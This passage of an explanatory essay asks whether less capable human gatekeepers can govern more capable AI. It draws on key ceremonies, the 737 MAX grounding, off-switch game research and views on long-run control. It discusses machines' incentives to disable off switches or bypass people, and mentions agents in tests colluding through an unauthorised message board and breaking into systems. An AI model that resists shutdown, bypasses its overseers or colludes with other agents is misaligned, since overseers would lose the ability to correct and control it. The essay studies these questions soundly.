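On these numbers, requiring three of seven keeps both risks low. Requiring five of seven makes more sense for backups that ICANN hopes never to use. Dishonest officers would also have to get past the safe controllers and the cameras. But the independence assumption failed in 2020, when the pandemic kept nearly all the officers at home at once. Some sent their keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes for them, and the ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three. Earlier that year, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill into it.

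The officers don't need to calculate signatures by hand, which none of them could do. As long as they keep their boxes locked, even a far more capable machine couldn't sign with the master key unless it persuaded enough people or found a flaw in the device. The officers also avoid several of the problems that defeat other overseers, because they make only a handful of decisions a year, follow a published script, and can stop to ask questions without harming anyone. A security team with thousands of alerts a day couldn't work this way.

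The officers can check that the people in the room are following the script and that the fingerprint matches, but they can't refuse an individual website. If they refused to sign anything for long enough, the existing signatures would expire. Computers that check signatures would then reject the root zone, and the people relying on them couldn't look up names. Because a refusal could cut off so many users, officers will hardly ever want to make one.

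The ceremony protects the master key and little else. Verisign signs the root zone with the working keys every day, with no crypto officer present, so a wrong entry in the root zone would get a valid signature. Many domains aren't signed at all, and many networks don't check signatures. An attacker who steals the password to a company's domain account can redirect its visitors, and the forged address may also have a valid signature. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need the master key either. The signatures also don't show that a website is honest, that its software is free of flaws or that a person wrote its content.

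## Can a less capable gatekeeper govern a more capable machine?

People often govern work they couldn't do themselves. The volunteers at an ICANN key ceremony can together prevent a signature that none of them could compute by hand. A hospital's board can dismiss a surgeon, and a judge who knows nothing about bridges can order an engineering firm to stop building one. Authority is the accepted right to decide, while competence is the ability to decide well. Outperforming its gatekeepers doesn't by itself give a machine their authority. Whether the gatekeepers can keep using that authority depends on what has supported it so far.

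### What lets people govern experts

In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes in less than five months killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA did, and the agency had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Even so, the 737 MAX stayed grounded until the FAA cleared it to fly 20 months later.

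Several things helped the FAA. It could turn to rival experts, including NASA and regulators from other countries. Boeing shared its interest in safety, because it can't sell aircraft that people are afraid to board. Boeing also faced sanctions, and in January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency. Finally, the FAA had time, because the grounded aircraft endangered nobody while engineers looked for the fault.

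But the FAA's authority did not make up for the gaps in its knowledge. In 2017 it approved the aircraft without fully understanding the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes. Deciding to keep the aircraft grounded after the crashes required much less expertise.

Gatekeepers can use machines as rival experts, but the machines won't be very independent, since models share many blind spots. Peterson and colleagues propose a defence against advanced weapons in which automated watchers monitor one another and act at once against any that malfunction. Opposing lawyers expose each other's mistakes because their clients want different outcomes. Two copies of a model have no clients with opposing interests, and the agents in OpenAI's test cooperated through a message board nobody had authorised. People would have to create the rivalry, for example by keeping the models from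 communicating and rewarding each for finding the other's errors.

Sanctions work less well on machines than on people. A court can't fine or imprison a machine, and fining its owner helps only while the owner can control it. A developer can threaten to delete a model, but the threat works only if deletion would interfere with the model's goals, and those goals also give the model a reason to disable the off switch. Human gatekeepers still have time to decide at some gates, such as code review, but not at others, such as network defence.

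Shared interests are harder to assess. A surgeon's pay, reputation and conscience all favour keeping patients alive, while a machine has whatever goals its training produced. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares the problem to that of a company setting wages so that its employees act in its interest. The paper notes that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, need not start with conflicting interests. The conflict arises because nobody can specify in advance a reward that leads to the right behaviour in every situation, just as no employment contract covers everything that might happen. The paper then examines how a machine would treat its off switch if it shared the person's interests but wasn't sure what they were.

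### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing considered keeping machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This is difficult because a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays on. Even a machine built only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

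Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the problem as a game with one machine, one person and one possible action. The machine can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows whether the action is good for them.

Suppose the software that guards a company's network can cut off a supplier's traffic. It calculates a 60% chance that doing so would benefit the company by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm the company by 10 units. Doing nothing is worth zero.

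| What the software does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Asks a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Asks a person who errs 30% of the time | 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 | 3 |
| Asks a person who errs 50% of the time | 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 | 1 |

A perfect judge stops the action only when it would do harm, which triples the action's value from 2 to 6 and gives the software a reason to leave the switch alone. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 6 − 10e. This exceeds 2, the value of acting without asking, only when e is below 0.4. If the person errs more often than that, the software does better by bypassing them.

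The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, G the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. If acting is better than doing nothing, the machine should ask only if e < (1 − p) × L ÷ (p × G + (1 − p) × L). When the benefit and the loss are equal, this simplifies to e < 1 − p, so the machine should defer only to a person whose error rate is lower than the machine's estimated chance of being wrong.

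| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate below which it defers, if loss and benefit are equal | The same, if the loss would be ten times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

In the game, the machine defers because it expects the person to judge a given action better than it can, so the result gives little reassurance about a less capable gatekeeper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

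The person does start with one advantage, because they know what they want. A machine could be better at everything else and still need to ask. But the advantage shrinks as the machine learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a machine that infers a fallible person's preferences from a series of orders. In the simulations, the machine gradually became less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It also served the person better than a machine that obeyed every order.

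High stakes can justify asking even a reviewer with poor judgment, as the last column of the table suggests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the reviewer's error rate differ between good and bad actions. Suppose a reviewer refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and 3% of harmless ones, roughly the share of all requests that Anthropic's users refuse in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, asking this reviewer is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 220 times as large as the benefit of a harmless action. Deleting a customer database could easily do that much harm, but most of an agent's daily actions would not.

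### When the assumptions fail

The game's most important assumption is that the machine shares the person's goals. A machine whose only goal is a high test score has no reason to ask anyone. The game also assumes that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the person's answer is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

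Designers could also make a mistake when they try to give a machine the right goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine with a 10% chance of a programming error that makes a serious harm look like a benefit. In half of those cases, the person loses 50 units, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, no set of orders makes the machine worth using. The machine is still uncertain about some things, but not about the thing it has wrong, so it ignores the order to shut down.

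If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can expect to gain 0.9. But this fails if the machine can avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey also tries compensating the machine, by its own measure of value, for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, so that it is indifferent. Then even a tiny benefit from dismantling the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the machine do so. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends seeking designs whose safety depends on one small, verified component, much as a formal proof depends on a short checking program, rather than on a flawless description of human values.

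Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, grants that the machine has the right goal but questions how well it can tell what a person wants. For example, a digital assistant might be 90% sure that its owner would like an expensive hotel. Booking it has an average value of 45 if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. If the chance that her answer is misleading exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. People misspeak, change their minds and deceive themselves, so their answers could easily be misleading more often than that.

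An ideal reasoner of this kind would always be willing to hear her answer, since it can ignore what she says. Neth therefore separates listening from deferring, which requires the assistant to do what she says. One can fairly reply that a machine with sensible initial beliefs is right not to defer to unreliable answers. But designers turned to deference because they couldn't describe human preferences correctly, and Neth argues that giving a machine the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

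The most important objection for a less capable gatekeeper is that the person and the machine may each have information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give a machine a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files, and the machine has code that works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. The machine can see which version the code is for, but only the person knows which version is running.

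| Version running | Value of running the older code | Value of running the newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| New | −1, because nothing happens | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the machine always asks, the person does best by approving on the new version and refusing on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This is the best policy, and under it the machine bypasses the person half the time. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that sees everything the person sees never needs to defer. Giving the person more information doesn't always help, and it can mean that the machine asks less often under the best policy.

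In these examples, bypassing the person benefits them only because the game assumes that the machine shares their goals. In practice, a gatekeeper can't easily tell whether a machine bypassed them because its judgement was better than theirs or because its goals were wrong. A company that trains its machines to judge for themselves when to ask would lose the ability to switch them off when that judgement is bad.

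*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and warns against building machines on models that ignore uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a machine useless, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Milli and colleagues found that a machine obeys too little if its model of the person leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more readily if the model includes things that turn out not to matter. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

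Other work tries to make a machine obey whether or not it trusts the person's judgement. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that maximise a single running total of reward, and proposes giving them several separate scores in strict order of priority. An agent would compare its options on safety first, including whether they leave the off switch working, and consider its task only among options that tie, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disabling the switch.

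This would come closer to authority in the ordinary sense, since the machine would obey whether or not it thought the person was right. Designers would still have to define the safety scores correctly and get a trained model to follow them. All these results also concern idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the theorems' decision rules, so the results identify incentives designers should worry about but don't predict how a particular model will behave.

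### Four views of long-run control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and a later book that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. He argues that people can't fully predict what a more intelligent system will do, understand its explanations, or verify that its software is safe. He also thinks that safety and obedience conflict. A perfectly obedient self-driving car would stop in the middle of the motorway if its passenger told it to. A car that waits for a safe place is already using its own judgement, and a car that drives its owner to the gym for the good of their health has taken control from them.

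Small risks also add up over time. If a safeguard has a 99.99% chance of holding each day, and the days are independent, it has about a one in three chance of holding for 30 years.

The best reply to Yampolskiy is that a limit on what people can guarantee for every possible system may not apply to a particular one. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Engineers can still prove that particular programs stop by writing them in a form that makes the proof possible. People could likewise refuse to use any system they can't verify, or limit what a system can reach without having to predict what it will do. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore stronger against a promise to control any machine permanently than against a plan to control which machines get built.

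Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants people to use that control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines the danger as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre agrees that a superhuman system with all three would be uncontrollable, and he wants governments to stop companies from building one. He recommends "Tool AI" instead, which might be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to act on its own across many fields.

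To enforce this, Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems. He thinks governments could check compliance because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Limits on running a system would also stop it from running too fast, which would give people some of the time the FAA had. He would add strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so that a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He leaves open building more powerful systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to.

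The main objection to these limits is that a country or company that ignored them could gain an advantage over those that kept them. Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. As developers learn to do more with the same chips, a fixed limit allows more capable systems, and many small agents can together do things that none of them could do alone. No institution can currently decide on behalf of humanity. Aguirre compares his limits to those on nuclear weapons, but a government can detect a bomb test far more easily than it can tell what a data centre is computing.

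Narayanan and Kapoor, whose account of the 2026 incidents appears above, are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they call for research into better controls, for usable tools based on existing research, and for changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They want AI control to become a profession, as computer security did. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent can do unlimited harm, and recommend defending against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

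Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies making those investments. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and say they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as hacking. Competitors have a reason to skip safeguards that slow them down, so Narayanan and Kapoor want liability and standards for how AI companies run themselves. A more basic objection is that their evidence comes from agents that were bad at hiding what they did. Controls that worked against those agents may not work against better ones, and no one could tell from past successes when the controls had stopped working.

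*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any machine bypassing human gatekeepers. Companies, governments and cultures respond to people partly because they depend on human work, taxes and attention. If machines supply more and more of these, each institution has less reason to consider what people want, even if every machine does as its owner asks. This could happen without any single breakthrough in AI capabilities.

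For example, a software project might let a machine sort proposed changes for review in one year and approve the small ones the next. Each step saves the maintainers time, and nobody takes a decision away from them. By the fifth year, the experienced maintainers have left, and nobody has trained new ones because there is little for them to do. The project's rules still give people the final word, but no one who remains can judge a disputed change.

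Critics ask why people wouldn't notice and reverse course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in this account and a similar one, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters, owners and courts could interrupt that progress or take back some of what they had delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the loss permanent disempowerment only if people no longer had a realistic way to restore their influence. People could meet that definition while alive and prosperous.

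To help people keep their influence when nobody needs their labour, Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. People would then still have an income and a stake as owners. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably ask why institutions that no longer depended on those owners would keep respecting their property.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

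Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate. Yampolskiy expects control to fail as capability grows, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hold with enough investment. If a smaller share of escape attempts succeeded as models became more capable, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, at least for the models tested. Aguirre's proposal depends on whether inspectors can detect a large unauthorised training run. Governments could test this by hiding some runs and asking the inspectors to find them.

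A platform could also test whether people can still take decisions back from the software. Once a year, its staff could decide every appeal for a week without it. If the work took longer and the mistakes increased from year to year, the platform would know that its right to overrule the machine was losing practical value. None of these tests would show what happens with systems far more capable than any that exist, and Yampolskiy's claim is mostly about such systems.

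Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about individual machines while Kulveit and colleagues are right about society. Even if every agent stayed within its limits, people could still end up with little influence by handing over so many decisions. Better control would prevent break-ins and runaway agents, but it wouldn't stop a company from replacing its human reviewers with machines.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone believed that building a superintelligence had a 90% chance of ending most diseases and a 10% chance of permanently ending human control. A person with a fatal illness might take this risk even if a healthy parent would not. Aguirre would object even to a machine that treated people well, because the future would then belong to the machine. Someone who cares only about how well people live could consider the same outcome a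 success.

A similar question arises at every gate where a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 appeals a month, and people would decide 60 of them wrongly while a machine would decide 30 wrongly. Keeping the people means 30 more wrong decisions a month. Someone who values only accuracy would let the machine decide. Others think that a person who loses their livelihood or their ability to speak online is owed a decision by somebody who can answer for it. They might accept 30 extra mistakes a month for that, but probably not 300.

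Better data on error rates can't settle that disagreement, but it can show what mistakes each choice would lead to. What counts as a mistake also depends on a standard that someone has to choose. A machine may apply a rule against contempt better than people do, but that doesn't determine whether Lena's community may use a word that others find hateful. A machine might also predict what people would decide after careful thought, perhaps more accurately than they could themselves. Anyone who thinks a rule gets its authority from the community's consent would still want the members to decide, while someone who cares only about the rule's content might accept the prediction.
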